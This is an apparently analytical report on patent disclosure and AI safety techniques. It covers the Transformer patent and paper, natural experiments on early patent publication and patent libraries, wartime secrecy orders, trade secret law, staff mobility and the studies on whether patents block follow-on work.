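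Anthropic's 2026 classifier paper reports how well the safeguard held up under attack. A patent examiner would not normally ask for such results, so a USPTO grant is no evidence that a safety technique works.

In *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges*, Rai collected drug patents that probably came from work with AI systems and found that they disclose virtually nothing about how the inventors used AI. Rai suggests that applicants fear being open about it because a patent requires a human inventor and an invention that isn't obvious, and heavy use of AI could cast doubt on both. These patents claim drugs rather than AI methods, so they may still disclose everything a chemist needs to make the drug. A lab whose models had helped invent a safety technique would have the same reason not to disclose how it found the technique.

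### The Transformer in a paper and in a patent

A paper and a patent on the same method can differ a lot, as they do for the Transformer. A Transformer processes text using attention, a mechanism in which learned weights determine how much information each token draws from the others. Google first filed a patent application on the Transformer in May 2017, and its researchers posted the paper *Attention Is All You Need* in June. The USPTO published the application in November 2018 and granted the patent in October 2019.

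| What a person reproducing the method needs | The paper | The patent |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism | Formulas and diagrams for attention | Much the same, with optional variants |
| The size of the network | Six layers in each half, eight attention "heads" per layer | "One or more" layers |
| Training data | 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences from a public collection | No particular dataset |
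| Training settings | The full schedule, and 12 hours on eight processors for the basic model | Conventional training methods, without the schedule |
| Which choices matter | Test scores for alternative designs | Alternatives without test scores |
| Code | A link to the researchers' code | None |
| What others may not do | Nothing | The claims |

The training schedule is a good example of know-how. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model's weights, and the paper sets it with this formula:

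learning rate = 512^(−0.5) × min(step^(−0.5), step × 4000^(−1.5))

The learning rate rises for the first 4,000 steps to a peak of about 0.0007, then slowly falls. Transformers of this early design often train badly without the gradual rise. An engineer with only the patent would have to discover that the rise is needed and then find a schedule that worked.

The paper had been public for a year when Google filed the full application in June 2018, so Google was not trying to hide anything. The patent is less useful than the paper because patent law requires much less than the paper provides. A competent team could probably have built a working Transformer from the patent after some experimentation, which is all that enablement demands, but by then anyone could download the code.

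This comparison covers only one pair of documents, and the Transformer was easier to explain than many safety techniques. But it suggests that offering labs ordinary patent protection in exchange for disclosure would produce documents more like Google's patent specification than its paper.

### Does patenting hold back papers?

A patent that discloses little does less harm if the inventor also publishes a good paper. Rantanen argues in *Peripheral Disclosure* that critics focus too narrowly on the patent document and overlook other disclosures that would not happen without a patent. After filing an application, the inventor can publish and discuss the invention without giving up the right to protect it. Google, for example, published its paper about three weeks after its first filing.

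The opposite worry is that scientists hold back papers while their lawyers prepare patent applications. *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (Blumenthal et al., 1997) reports a survey of 2,167 life scientists at American universities. About 20% had delayed publishing by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. The survey covered several reasons for delay, including allowing time to apply for a patent, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of undesired results, so patents don't account for all of it.

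Patenting doesn't seem to make scientists publish less. In *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction of (Public) Research Output* (2009), Azoulay, Ding and Stuart followed the careers of 3,862 academic life scientists. Those who patented went on to publish more, and the quality of their papers didn't fall, although their research may have shifted towards questions of commercial interest.

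Academics need papers for their careers, but researchers at an AI lab may need their employer's permission to publish. If a lab would have published anyway, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, a patent can only delay publication. Rantanen's argument applies to techniques that a lab would otherwise keep secret. For those, the most valuable effect of a patent might be that the lab lets its researchers write the paper.

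### Language models as patent readers

Much of the evidence that people don't learn from patents dates from when a person had to read them. A language model can search millions of specifications by meaning rather than keyword, translate those in Japanese or Chinese, and put legal prose into ordinary language. *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) calls patent filings the world's largest open-source intelligence database and argues that their audience has changed. *The Patent Disclosure Trap* (Quinn, 2026) raises a similar worry about medicine, that AI could weaken the economic foundation of drug discovery.

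Both titles present disclosure as having become more dangerous for the owner. This is plausible, since a rival could have a model read every application a lab has filed and infer what the lab is working on. That would strengthen the concern, modeled by Horstmann and colleagues, that patents reveal to outsiders where the profits are. Labs would then want more protection in return for each disclosure. An attacker could also ask a model how a safeguard works and where it might be weak.

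How much language models help honest readers depends on what makes a patent hard to use. Models are good at handling vague terms and tedious repetition. They can sometimes guess an omitted setting from other published work, and a model that can run experiments could try many of the variants in a long list. But if a patent leaves out the data mix, a model can't extract it from the text. Prophetic examples may become more of a problem, because a summary can easily make a prediction such as "the classifier blocks 95% of attacks" look like a finding.

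If more companies used AI tools to read patents, they would also find it harder to deny knowing about them, because a court may not believe that nobody at a lab knew about a patent its own software had flagged as relevant. Some lawyers might respond by telling engineers to keep their AI tools away from patents too.

Ouellette and Reinecke warn that applicants could also use generative AI to flood the patent system with applications that sound plausible but are wrong. Readers would then have to search through more applications, and they would have less reason to trust them unless somebody checked whether the inventions worked.

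### Proposed remedies and the objections to them

Some fixes would take little effort. Freilich and Ouellette have proposed that the USPTO require clear labels on prophetic examples, according to Written Description's *USPTO should require prophetic examples to be clearly labeled to avoid confusion* (2019). Freilich also proposes that applicants explain why they expect an experiment to work, and that they get time after filing to replace predictions with real results. For safety techniques, a legislature could go further and require test results before granting any protection.

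Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal go further, suggesting that applicants for AI-related patents could deposit cleaned-up training data, model weights or a working program with the patent office. Examiners or outside auditors could then reproduce the invention under a confidentiality agreement and confirm that it works, which nobody currently checks. But the public would not see the deposit, so other developers would learn no more than they do now. By contrast, other scientists can access deposited microorganisms after the patent is granted.

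Bonadio and colleagues also describe a scheme in which the applicant would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and data, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the model produces the results the patent claims. They expect this to let a skilled reader reconstruct the invention while the model stays secret. That seems unlikely, since a zero-knowledge proof is designed to reveal nothing except that a statement is true. The scheme would make patents more trustworthy, but it wouldn't teach readers more about how the inventions work.

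Readers would learn much more from a public deposit, but for safeguards it could be dangerous. Anyone who obtained a classifier's weights could practise attacks on it in private, and the training data for a chemical weapons classifier might contain the information it is supposed to block. Training code would be a better choice because it contains much of the know-how that specifications omit and is less useful to an attacker than a finished classifier. Where the weights or data are needed, the patent office could release them only to developers who agree to keep them confidential. It would then have to decide who qualifies and protect the collection from foreign intelligence services.

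The usual objection to strict disclosure rules is that inventors can choose not to patent. Seymore (2016), in *Symposium*, explains that lax rules give the public too little information, while stringent ones may push some inventors into trade secrecy, which discloses nothing. In Anton and Yao's model, an innovator with a large advance also gives up the patent in order to reveal less. A lab that would have patented its classifier with a vague specification might keep it secret if a patent required working code.

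Devlin objects on different grounds, arguing that demanding more disclosure reduces the reward for inventing and so leads to fewer inventions. This matters less when the aim is to get labs to publish techniques they already have and would have developed anyway to make their products usable. If a lab receives a right to exclude others from using a technique but teaches them almost nothing about it, the public may be worse off than if the technique had stayed secret.

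Nobody knows how much a fuller disclosure would help someone use a technique, but it would be fairly easy to find out. Ouellette suggested asking programmers to implement made-up software patents with different kinds of disclosure, then comparing how long they took and how well their programs ran. Researchers could do the same with a small screening classifier, giving some teams a conventional specification and others the specification with training code or test data. They could also give the task to AI coding agents, which would make the experiment cheap to repeat, but the technique would have to be too new for the agents to have learned about it elsewhere.

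## Natural experiments on disclosure and secrecy

Economists use natural experiments to test whether the information disclosed in patents leads to new inventions, which surveys and readability scores can't show. In these experiments, a change in law or circumstance makes some inventors disclose more or less than others for reasons that have little to do with how good their inventions are. Simply comparing firms that disclose a lot with firms that disclose little doesn't settle the question, because a company with strong researchers may both publish more and attract more imitators.

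The usual calculation is called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

Suppose a patent library opens in a town, and the town's inventors go from 20 patents a year to 26. Meanwhile, a similar town without a library goes from 20 to 23. Subtracting the second town's increase from the first's gives an estimated effect of three extra patents a year. This estimate is right only if patenting would have grown by the same amount in both towns without the library. Researchers can check whether patenting in the two towns moved together before the library opened, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without it.

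### Publishing applications sooner

Before late 2000, the USPTO kept applications secret until it granted a patent, and it never published the ones that failed. The wait averaged about three and a half years. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required applications filed from 29 November 2000 to be published 18 months after filing, with an exception for inventors who don't file abroad. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed early publication in a letter to the Senate, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle the flow of new inventions.

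*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) tested this prediction with 316,563 US patents filed between 1998 and 2003. Each had a "twin", a European application for the same invention. The European Patent Office had published applications at 18 months since the 1970s, so the new law changed publication timing only for the American twin. Comparing the twins largely cancels out differences in quality between inventions.

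After the law took effect, US patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years, relative to their twins, or roughly two extra citations for a typical patent in the sample. The time from filing to the first few citations fell by 25% to 29%. Part of this fall is automatic, because other inventors can't cite an application before it is public. The increase in citations is more informative, because Hegde and colleagues counted those from the date of publication. Over the first three years, however, US patents received slightly fewer citations than expected.

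Hegde and colleagues also looked for signs of duplicated work. After the change, patents on loosely related subjects became more alike, while the most similar patents moved slightly further apart. They interpret this as inventors borrowing more from distant work and avoiding inventions that others had already filed on. The evidence for avoidance is fragile, because the most similar patents no longer moved apart when the researchers compared the patents' text instead of the categories assigned by patent offices. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence that duplication fell. It measured how often one application blocked a later one, and found a decline in both the US and European patent systems.

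Research spending rose too. The law brought patent publication forward by more in fields where the USPTO had been especially slow. Listed companies in fields where publication moved forward by about 16 months more than average raised their research spending by about 4%. Hegde and colleagues calculate that a government would have to raise its research tax credit from 20% to around 26% to get the same effect. The laureates' fear that early publication would stifle invention therefore looks wrong, at least for firms that were already patenting.

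The main weakness of the twin comparison is that the European application was already public, often in English. The study measures what happened when a second patent office published the same information, so it probably understates the effect of revealing something new. The act also introduced a right to royalties for use between publication and grant, so it changed protection slightly as well as disclosure. The law brought publication forward by about two years according to the 2022 draft, but by about a year and a half according to the journal version, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023).

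Hegde and colleagues found the largest effects where knowledge had spread least. They repeated the comparison using twins filed in Japan, whose patent office publishes in Japanese. The delay before a US patent's first citation fell by 37% relative to these twins, compared with 20% in the equivalent test with European ones. The law made very little difference to applications filed under an international treaty. WIPO already published these in a single collection that inventors everywhere could search.

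#### Winners and losers

An average can hide firms that lost from the change. Kim and Valentine (2021), in *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures*, studied the same law and found that innovation rose at firms whose rivals now revealed more, and fell at firms whose own work the law exposed. They ranked firms by comparing how long patents had stayed secret before the law:

relative gain = ln(rivals' average delay / firm's own average delay)

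Suppose a firm's applications used to stay secret for four years and its rivals' for two. Under the new law, the firm loses two and a half years of secrecy and sees its rivals' work only six months sooner, so its score is ln(2/4), or about −0.7. A firm in the opposite position scores +0.7.

Hegde and colleagues object that a firm's own delays may reflect its size or legal spending, which could affect its research in other ways, so they used the average delay in each field instead. The pattern is still plausible, and it would be a problem for a voluntary bargain. Congress imposed 18-month publication on nearly everyone who patents, so firms that lost by revealing their work also gained from reading their rivals'. Under a voluntary bargain, a lab that expects to lose more than it gains from disclosure can choose not to file.

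Kim (2019), in *Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation*, analysed the wording of patents and found that, among firms that did have to publish, those with the most to lose rewrote their patents to hide signals about their business that competitors could exploit. If a legislature required labs to publish safety techniques sooner, the labs might similarly publish earlier but disclose less.

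Earlier publication also helped inventors find licensees. Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, found that after the law, biomedical licensing deals happened about ten months sooner, often shortly after the application became public. A licence can include help from the inventor's staff, who can pass on know-how that the specification leaves out.

### Opening patent libraries

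The 1999 act changed when patents became public. A study of libraries shows what happened when published patents became easier to reach. Before the internet, inventors had to travel to the patent office near Washington, or to one of a few libraries that held copies, to search the full collection. In 1975 there were 20 such libraries, mostly in the industrial Midwest and on the East Coast. The USPTO then set out to open at least one in every state, and had done so by 1997.

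*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compared the areas around 45 of the new patent libraries with the areas around 267 other libraries. These other libraries were mostly in the same states and already held other government documents, such as laws. In the five years after a patent library opened, inventors living within 15 miles obtained about 3.2 more patents a year per 100,000 residents than expected from the comparison areas, an increase of 18%. With other comparison groups, the increase ranged from 8% to 20%.

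This design is unusually good at separating the effect of reading patents from the effect of their power to exclude. Patents had the same legal force in every town, and the only thing that changed was how easily people could read them. If patents taught readers nothing, access to a patent library should have made no difference.

Several details suggest that people were learning from the documents. The increase was strongest in chemistry, where patents tend to be specific and researchers report using them. It came mainly from patents containing words that were new to the area but that inventors elsewhere had already used. It shrank with distance from the library, and most visitors lived within about 20 miles. Inventors don't seem to have moved closer to the libraries, since patenting did not fall significantly around the nearest comparison library.

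The biggest doubt about the study is that libraries applied to join the programme. A librarian who expected a local boom in invention would have had reason to apply just before it started. Furman and colleagues think this is unlikely. Honolulu and the small town of Big Rapids, Michigan, got patent libraries before San Francisco did, and some librarians said that the annual training sessions in Washington had attracted them. When the researchers compared towns only with others that got their libraries later, the increase was still 13%. Another doubt is that they measured patents rather than inventions, and a library might also have taught people which inventions they could patent.

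Even if the result is correct, it applies more to chemistry than to software. Developers can also now read any published US patent online for free, so improving access would achieve much less than it did in 1980. Better access would not remove the remaining obstacles, which are vague writing, missing details and the fear of lawsuits.

### Wartime secrecy orders

During the Second World War the US government did nearly the opposite and restricted disclosure. A law of July 1940 let the USPTO order inventors to keep their applications secret if publication might endanger public safety or defence. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reports that officials sealed about 11,200 applications, roughly one in 25 filed during the war, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. While an order lasted, the inventor got no patent and could be fined or imprisoned for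 up to two years for disclosing the invention without permission. In November 1945 the USPTO lifted nearly all the orders at once.

Officials had chosen important inventions to seal, so comparing sealed patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. The sealed patents received more citations than others of the same type and year. Gross instead used the fact that the secrecy orders all ended together, so an application filed in 1940 could have been secret for five years, while one filed in mid-1945 was secret for only a few months. If secrecy discourages later work, the earlier sealed patents should have done worse relative to other patents of the same age and type.

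Across all sealed patents, Gross found no such effect on the chance of being cited by a later patent. He found one only after separating companies that did research for the government's wartime science agency from those that didn't. Among the companies that didn't, sealed patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. He detected no difference among the agency's contractors.

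This result appears in only part of the sample, so it deserves some caution, but there is a good explanation for it. Contractors could ask permission to share a sealed invention with military suppliers, so other engineers could still build on it. Gross also found a similar pattern when he traced new technical words from patent titles instead of citations. Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on invention only temporarily. The difference between long and short secrecy showed up in patents filed three or four years after the original, and then faded.

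To study commercial use, Gross searched five editions of the catalogue of Du Pont, then America's largest chemical manufacturer, published between 1938 and 1956. He looked for 572 word stems for chemical compounds and processes that had first appeared in patent titles during the war. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition, but almost none of those from sealed patents did in 1944 or 1946. In the later editions there was no significant difference between the two groups. This suggests that secrecy kept new products off the market for a while, but the evidence comes from one company, and other firms may have sold products that did the same job.

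Companies with many sealed applications also tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and for some this lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and those without government contracts reacted most strongly. Gross can't be sure whether these companies gave up the research or only stopped applying for patents on it. He thinks they more likely gave it up, because otherwise large firms would have reacted more.

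These orders were much harsher than ordinary trade secrecy. They withheld the patent, often kept the product off the market and stopped the inventor from discussing the work, and Gross can't separate the three effects. A lab that keeps a refusal recipe secret can still use it in its own chatbot and may let staff discuss parts of it at conferences, so its secrecy should do less damage than a wartime order did. The citation records begin in 1947, so they miss any follow-on patents granted before then.

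Secrecy did, however, keep the inventions from spreading, as the government wanted. Words from the titles of sealed patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders ended. This is some evidence that secrecy can keep details of a safeguard out of circulation for several years, which matters if those details would help someone steal model weights or build a weapon.

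### Stronger protection for trade secrets

Unlike these experiments, changes in state trade secret law altered how attractive secrecy was to an inventor who could choose between it and a patent. From the 1980s onwards, American states replaced their judge-made rules on trade secrets with versions of a model statute, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. They did so in different years, so researchers can compare companies in states that had adopted the act with companies in states that hadn't yet.

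Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, scored how far each state's new trade secret statute strengthened protection beyond the old rules. One item in the score was whether a secret had to be in continuous business use, a requirement that would exclude many failed experiments. Png found that companies, mainly larger ones and those in high-technology industries, spent more on research where protection became stronger. Advocates of disclosure tend to overlook this point in favour of trade secrecy. A government that weakened trade secret law to push labs towards publishing might also get less research.

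Ganglmair and Reimers (2019), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, used the same statutes to study which inventions companies stopped patenting. They found that stronger protection for secrets reduced patents on processes more than patents on products. The lost patents were therefore disproportionately for inventions that outsiders can't work out from a product. Refusal training and weight protection are also hidden from outsiders in this way.

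Both studies have weaknesses. States chose when to adopt the act, perhaps in response to local industry. Large companies also do research in several states, while the data may place each company in only one. Since 2016, a federal law has let owners sue over trade secrets nationwide, so state statutes matter less than they did. Still, the results suggest that trade secret law can shift the choice between patents and secrecy. Gross, citing related work by Png, says large firms are especially responsive, and AI labs are now very large firms.

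#### When employees can't join a rival

Trade secret law also affects where people can work. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager from starting a job at Quaker Oats for several months. He hadn't taken any documents, but the court reasoned that he would inevitably rely on what he knew about PepsiCo's plans. Lawyers call this the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which courts in some states have accepted and others have rejected.

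*Trade Secrets and Innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) compared inventors in states whose courts adopted the doctrine with inventors elsewhere, and found that it harmed innovation, as measured by the inventors' patents. Png measured companies' research spending instead, so the two studies may both be right. A company that worries less about departing staff taking its secrets might spend more on research but patent less of what it finds. Contigiani and colleagues thought that such a shift towards secrecy explained part of their result.

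The data didn't support their expectation that another part would come from inventors being stuck in one place and meeting fewer new ideas to combine with their own. The results better fitted the explanation that people who can't easily change employers have less reason to show other employers how good they are.

That motive is probably strong at AI labs, where researchers build reputations through papers and other labs compete to hire them. If a lab made it harder for its staff to leave, they might push less hard for permission to publish.

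### Why staff movement matters among AI labs

Engineers take know-how with them when they change jobs. Someone who has trained a screening classifier knows which data made it worse, which bugs looked like successes and which results to distrust. A new employer can benefit from this general skill without receiving any documents. Armstrong, Glaeser and colleagues note that employees make about 80% of American inventions, and that former employees of established firms start many of the new competitors.

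The AI industry fits this description closely. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, joined Anthropic in 2024. Both companies are based in San Francisco, and California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. California courts have also rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine. A researcher there can usually move straight to a rival, but can't take files or reveal specific secrets. English courts enforce reasonable restrictions on joining a competitor, which can limit moves by Google DeepMind's staff in London.

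Where researchers move freely between labs, a patent's disclosure adds less, because several labs may already employ someone who understands the technique. But researchers mostly move between companies that can afford them. A university group or a small developer abroad is much less likely to recruit a senior safety researcher from OpenAI, so it depends more on published documents.

Policies on patents and on staff can also work against each other. A disclosure bargain that led labs to publish a dozen patent specifications a year would do little good if they also used trade secret suits to discourage people from changing jobs. No natural experiment has compared patents with job changes as ways of spreading knowledge among AI labs, so it isn't possible to say how many patents would make up for each researcher deterred from moving.

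### How disclosure can matter if few people read patents

Lemley's claim that virtually everyone in information technology ignores patents could be consistent with the library and publication studies, because a few readers may be enough to produce the effects those studies found. An area with 725,000 people, the average around a new patent library, would need only about 23 extra patents a year to match the increase that Furman and colleagues found. Two or three dozen regular visitors could account for that, even if no other engineer in the area ever read a patent.

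A single reader of a patent can also have a large effect. Furman and colleagues discuss the antibiotic Zithromax, which began as a compound patented by Pliva, a company in what is now Croatia. Scientists at Pfizer came across the patent, and Pfizer licensed the drug and sold it worldwide. An AI lab could assign one specialist to read patents and pass on anything useful.

Patent disclosure can help even when engineers learn nothing technical from it. When a company's lawyers find that a rival has already applied to patent an idea, the research team can work on something else. This could explain why duplication fell after the 1999 act even if most inventors paid no attention to it. A potential customer can also learn from a patent that an invention exists and then ask the owner to explain it.

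The studies also cover many fields besides information technology, so software developers could ignore patents almost completely without changing the averages much. The library effect was strongest in chemistry, and Ouellette's surveys found a similar divide between fields.

Reduced duplication counts as a success in Hegde and colleagues' study, but in AI safety it could mean that fewer systems are protected. If two drug companies develop the same pill, society has paid for the research twice and still has one pill, whereas if two labs each develop a screening classifier, both of their chatbots are safer. A lab that dropped its classifier because a rival had filed first would save some research money, but its users would lose a safeguard unless the lab bought a licence or found a substitute.

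### How far the results apply to AI safety

Most of the evidence comes from fields that move more slowly than AI. In the years before the 1999 act, US patents took an average of 31 months to issue, and those on transmitting digital information took about 48, so publishing applications at 18 months disclosed inventions much sooner. The USPTO now decides most applications faster, so early publication gains much less time. AI techniques also go out of date sooner.

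One finding points the other way. Hegde and colleagues found that companies in fields with short technology cycles increased their research spending the most after the act. Early information is more valuable in a fast-moving field, as long as it arrives in time. But Hegde and colleagues measured the length of a cycle by how quickly later patents cited earlier ones, and even after the act, patents took more than two years on average to receive their first citation. So a field could count as fast by that measure and still move far more slowly than AI.

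Patent citations are also a poor measure of whether anyone uses a technique. Patent examiners add many of them, including most of those in Gross's wartime data, and an examiner may cite a document the inventor has never seen. Earlier publication lets examiners find applications sooner, which could account for some of the extra citations after 1999. The rise in research spending doesn't depend on citations, so it is better evidence that companies responded.

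Citations also miss a lot of use. A developer who reads a specification and adds the safeguard to a chatbot creates no citation unless it also files for a patent. HaloGuard's developers released a family of classifiers much like Anthropic's, but a study based on patents would not record this if they never filed. None of these studies measures how many systems run a working safeguard or how much harm it prevents, which is what matters for safety.

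AI safety researchers also share a great deal already, through papers, open code and job changes. The weak effect on treaty applications suggests that publishing the same knowledge again achieves little. Patent law can also encourage companies to publish papers. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* finds that companies published more scientific papers after the 2011 reform that moved the United States to awarding patents to the first inventor to file. A paper can stop a competitor from patenting the same idea. For a safety technique, a paper may be better than a patent, since it usually explains more and restricts nobody.

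The largest gap in this evidence is that neither the 1999 act nor the libraries led anyone to reveal an invention they would otherwise have kept secret. They changed how soon or how easily people could read patents that inventors had already chosen to file. The trade secret studies are closer to a lab's choice, and they suggest that when secrecy becomes more attractive, inventors stop patenting hidden processes first. Getting them to patent those processes again would probably take a much stronger incentive than publication a few months earlier.

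## Studies of whether patents stop others from using an invention

A lab that patents a safety technique can forbid other developers to use it, but it can also earn money by selling them licences. The harm from offering patents in exchange for publication therefore depends largely on how often licensing fails.

### Why licensing fails

In *Can Patents Deter Innovation?*, Heller and Eisenberg (1998) warned that biomedical research could suffer from an "anticommons", in which a resource goes underused because too many people can keep others out. This is the opposite of the problem with a commons, such as a shared pasture, which is overused because nobody can keep others out. Heller's original example was Moscow in the early 1990s, where shops stood empty because several parties held rights over each one and any of them could veto its use. Traders sold goods from kiosks outside instead.

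Patents can have the same effect when a product needs several of them. Suppose a screening classifier depends on patents held by *n* owners, and the amounts developers would pay for it are spread evenly between zero and $100,000. If each owner sets its fee without consulting the others, the result is:

share of developers that buy = 1 / (n + 1)

A single owner would charge $50,000, and half the developers would buy. Five owners would charge about $17,000 each, or about $83,000 in total, and only a sixth of the developers would buy. The five would together earn less than the single owner, because each ignores the sales the others lose because of its fee. They would earn more by licensing jointly through a patent pool.

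Even a single patent can block improvements if its owner doesn't know how much the invention is worth to other people. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) models an owner who makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer to a developer with an idea for an improvement. Suppose the improvement costs $55,000 to develop and is equally likely to be worth $100,000 or $60,000, and only the developer knows which. The developer would always pay a fee of $5,000, but would pay $45,000 only if the improvement is worth $100,000. The owner asks for $45,000 because it earns $22,500 on average, compared with $5,000 from the lower fee, and as a result half of the improvements are never developed.

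Without the patent, two developers in this model could attempt the improvement, but if both do, each has only a 50% chance of winning the reward and expects to lose money, so each sometimes holds back. With these numbers, somebody makes the improvement 65% of the time, compared with 50% under the patent. But if only one improvement in twenty were the valuable kind, the patent owner would charge $5,000, and developers would make every improvement with the patent but only about a third without it. So theory alone can't settle whether patents hinder later work.

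### Patents that judges struck down

Comparing patents that courts uphold with patents that they strike down would be misleading, because owners fight hardest for the most promising inventions. Galasso and Schankerman avoided this problem by using random assignment at the Federal Circuit, where a computer picks three judges for each case. Some judges voted against only 24% of the patents they saw, and others against 76%. If three judges each vote against 30% of patents, the chance that at least two of them reject a given patent is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. If they each vote against half, the chance is 50%. Owners who are assigned harsher judges therefore lose more often, for reasons unrelated to how promising their inventions are.

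The study covers 1,357 court decisions from 1983 to 2008. When the court struck down at least one of a patent's claims, citations from other inventors' patents rose by about 50% over the next five years. The increase began only after two years, which is more consistent with new research than with publicity from the case. Patents close to expiry showed no increase, which we would expect if the right to exclude had been holding other inventors back.

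This experiment is almost the reverse of Furman and colleagues' library study, in which patents became easier to read but kept their legal force. When a court strikes down a patent, the owner loses the right to exclude others from using the invention, but everything the patent disclosed stays public.

The effect differs greatly between fields. Galasso and Schankerman estimate that losing a patent raised citations by 178% in computers and communications, 203% in electronics and 320% in medical instruments and biotechnology. They found no significant effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. In the affected fields, products combine many patented parts with different owners, which is broadly consistent with the anticommons argument. However, the estimates for single fields are imprecise, and the effect in electronics was not significant when the researchers analysed that field separately.

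The blocking also came almost entirely from large owners and fell on small firms. When the court struck down a patent whose owner had obtained more than 102 patents in the previous five years, citations to it from firms with fewer than five patents rose by about 520%. Galasso and Schankerman suggest that small firms are blocked because they have no patents to trade or to threaten a countersuit with. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are large companies in computing, so a start-up that wanted to build on one of their patented safeguards would seem the most likely to be blocked.

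A larger European study only partly supports this. *Patents, Freedom to Operate, and Follow-on Innovation* (Gaessler, Harhoff and colleagues, 2025) examined about 38,000 patents that outsiders had challenged at the European Patent Office soon after grant. The examiner who granted a patent sometimes sits on the panel that hears the challenge, mostly because few colleagues know the field, and panels that include the examiner are less likely to strike the patent down. The researchers used this difference between panels to estimate that striking down a patent increased citations by others by 16%. Hegde and colleagues attributed a similar gain of 14.7% to earlier publication, but the two studies cover different patents and legal changes, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give the net effect of a patent.

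The European effect was strongest for inventions of very low and very high value. Low-value inventions may not be worth negotiating a licence for. Gaessler and colleagues conclude that owners of high-value inventions don't want to equip their competitors. This is discouraging if a lab wants to be the only safe supplier, because no improvement in the licensing process would persuade it to license its technique.

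Gaessler and colleagues also tried to reproduce the American results. They found a similar average effect for valuable patents alone, but did not find that large owners block small followers. Across all challenged patents, they found almost no effect in fields where products combine many inventions, and an increase of about 29% in other fields. Among patents that had also been in infringement disputes, the effect appeared only in fields where products combine many inventions.

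One explanation is that a developer who needs ten patents gains little when a court removes one of them. Gaessler, Harhoff and Sorg (2019), in *Bargaining Failure and Freedom to Operate*, argue that finding no effect in such a field may mean that the other nine patents still block the developer. Patents that reach the Federal Circuit are unusually valuable, so removing one may be enough to open a technology. A policy that encouraged every lab to patent its safety techniques would add many overlapping patents at once, so studies of removing one patent at a time could understate the policy's effect.

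Galasso and Schankerman warn that their findings don't justify abolishing patents, since inventors did the original research expecting to have them. This concern matters less for safety techniques that labs would develop anyway. Their companion paper, *Patent rights, innovation, and firm exit*, found that losing a patent affected later innovation by small and medium-sized owners, but found no significant effect on large ones. Requiring big labs to license their safety patents might therefore do little to reduce their future research.

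### Genes and engineered mice

Studies of human genes cover narrower technologies and measure research more directly. Around 2000, the company Celera and the public Human Genome Project were both sequencing the human genome. Celera protected its data by contract. Academics could look at the sequences if they agreed not to redistribute them, and companies had to negotiate a licence before using them in a product. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, within about two years.

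Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* compared genes that Celera had held with genes that had always been public. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by roughly 20% to 30%. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended, apparently because scientists had begun work on the unrestricted genes and stayed with them.

Sampat and Williams (2019) studied gene patents in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* and got a different answer. They matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so a simple comparison would have made patents look better for later work than they were. They therefore compared genes in granted and rejected applications, and also used differences in how lenient the patent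 examiners were. By both methods, patents had no important effect on later work.

There are several likely reasons for the difference:

- **Access.** Celera controlled the data, so a scientist had to accept its terms before starting. Anyone could read the sequence in a published patent application and begin work, at the risk of a lawsuit that might never come.
- **Comparison group.** Celera's genes competed for attention with genes that came without conditions. Sampat and Williams compared patented genes with genes in failed applications, which may also have discouraged people while the applications were pending.
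- **Enforcement.** Celera's users had signed an agreement and knew what it forbade. Many scientists who used patented genes probably didn't know about the patents.

The Celera study is therefore better evidence about sharing secrets by contract than about patents. Sharing a safeguard under a confidentiality agreement could discourage other developers more than patenting it, which would let everyone read about it. But other work finds that patents themselves discourage research. *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?* (Murray and Stern, 2007) followed 169 biotechnology discoveries that their inventors had both published and patented. After the patents were granted, citations to the papers fell relative to the number the researchers expected.

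Research on engineered mice has examined what happens when a patent owner relaxes its terms. DuPont controlled patents on the OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer, and on Cre-lox, a method for switching genes on or off in particular tissues. It restricted how scientists could share the mice and sought rights in discoveries they made using the mice. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that let academics use and share both technologies much more freely.

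Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared research on these mice with research on engineered mice that the agreements didn't cover. Follow-on research increased, and much of the increase came from scientists exploring new directions. Such exploration would be valuable in AI safety, where nobody knows yet which methods will work on more capable systems. But the agreements also made the mice easier to obtain, so the study can't isolate the effect of the patents. In AI safety, the nearest equivalent to the mice may be access to a lab's model, which no patent licence would include.

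### Scientists who don't check for patents

In *View from the Bench*, Walsh, Cho and Cohen (2005) asked biomedical researchers whether patents had interfered with their work. None of the 381 academics had abandoned a project because of somebody else's patent, and only about 1% had changed or delayed one. They had far more trouble getting materials from other scientists, who failed to fulfil almost a fifth of their most recent requests.

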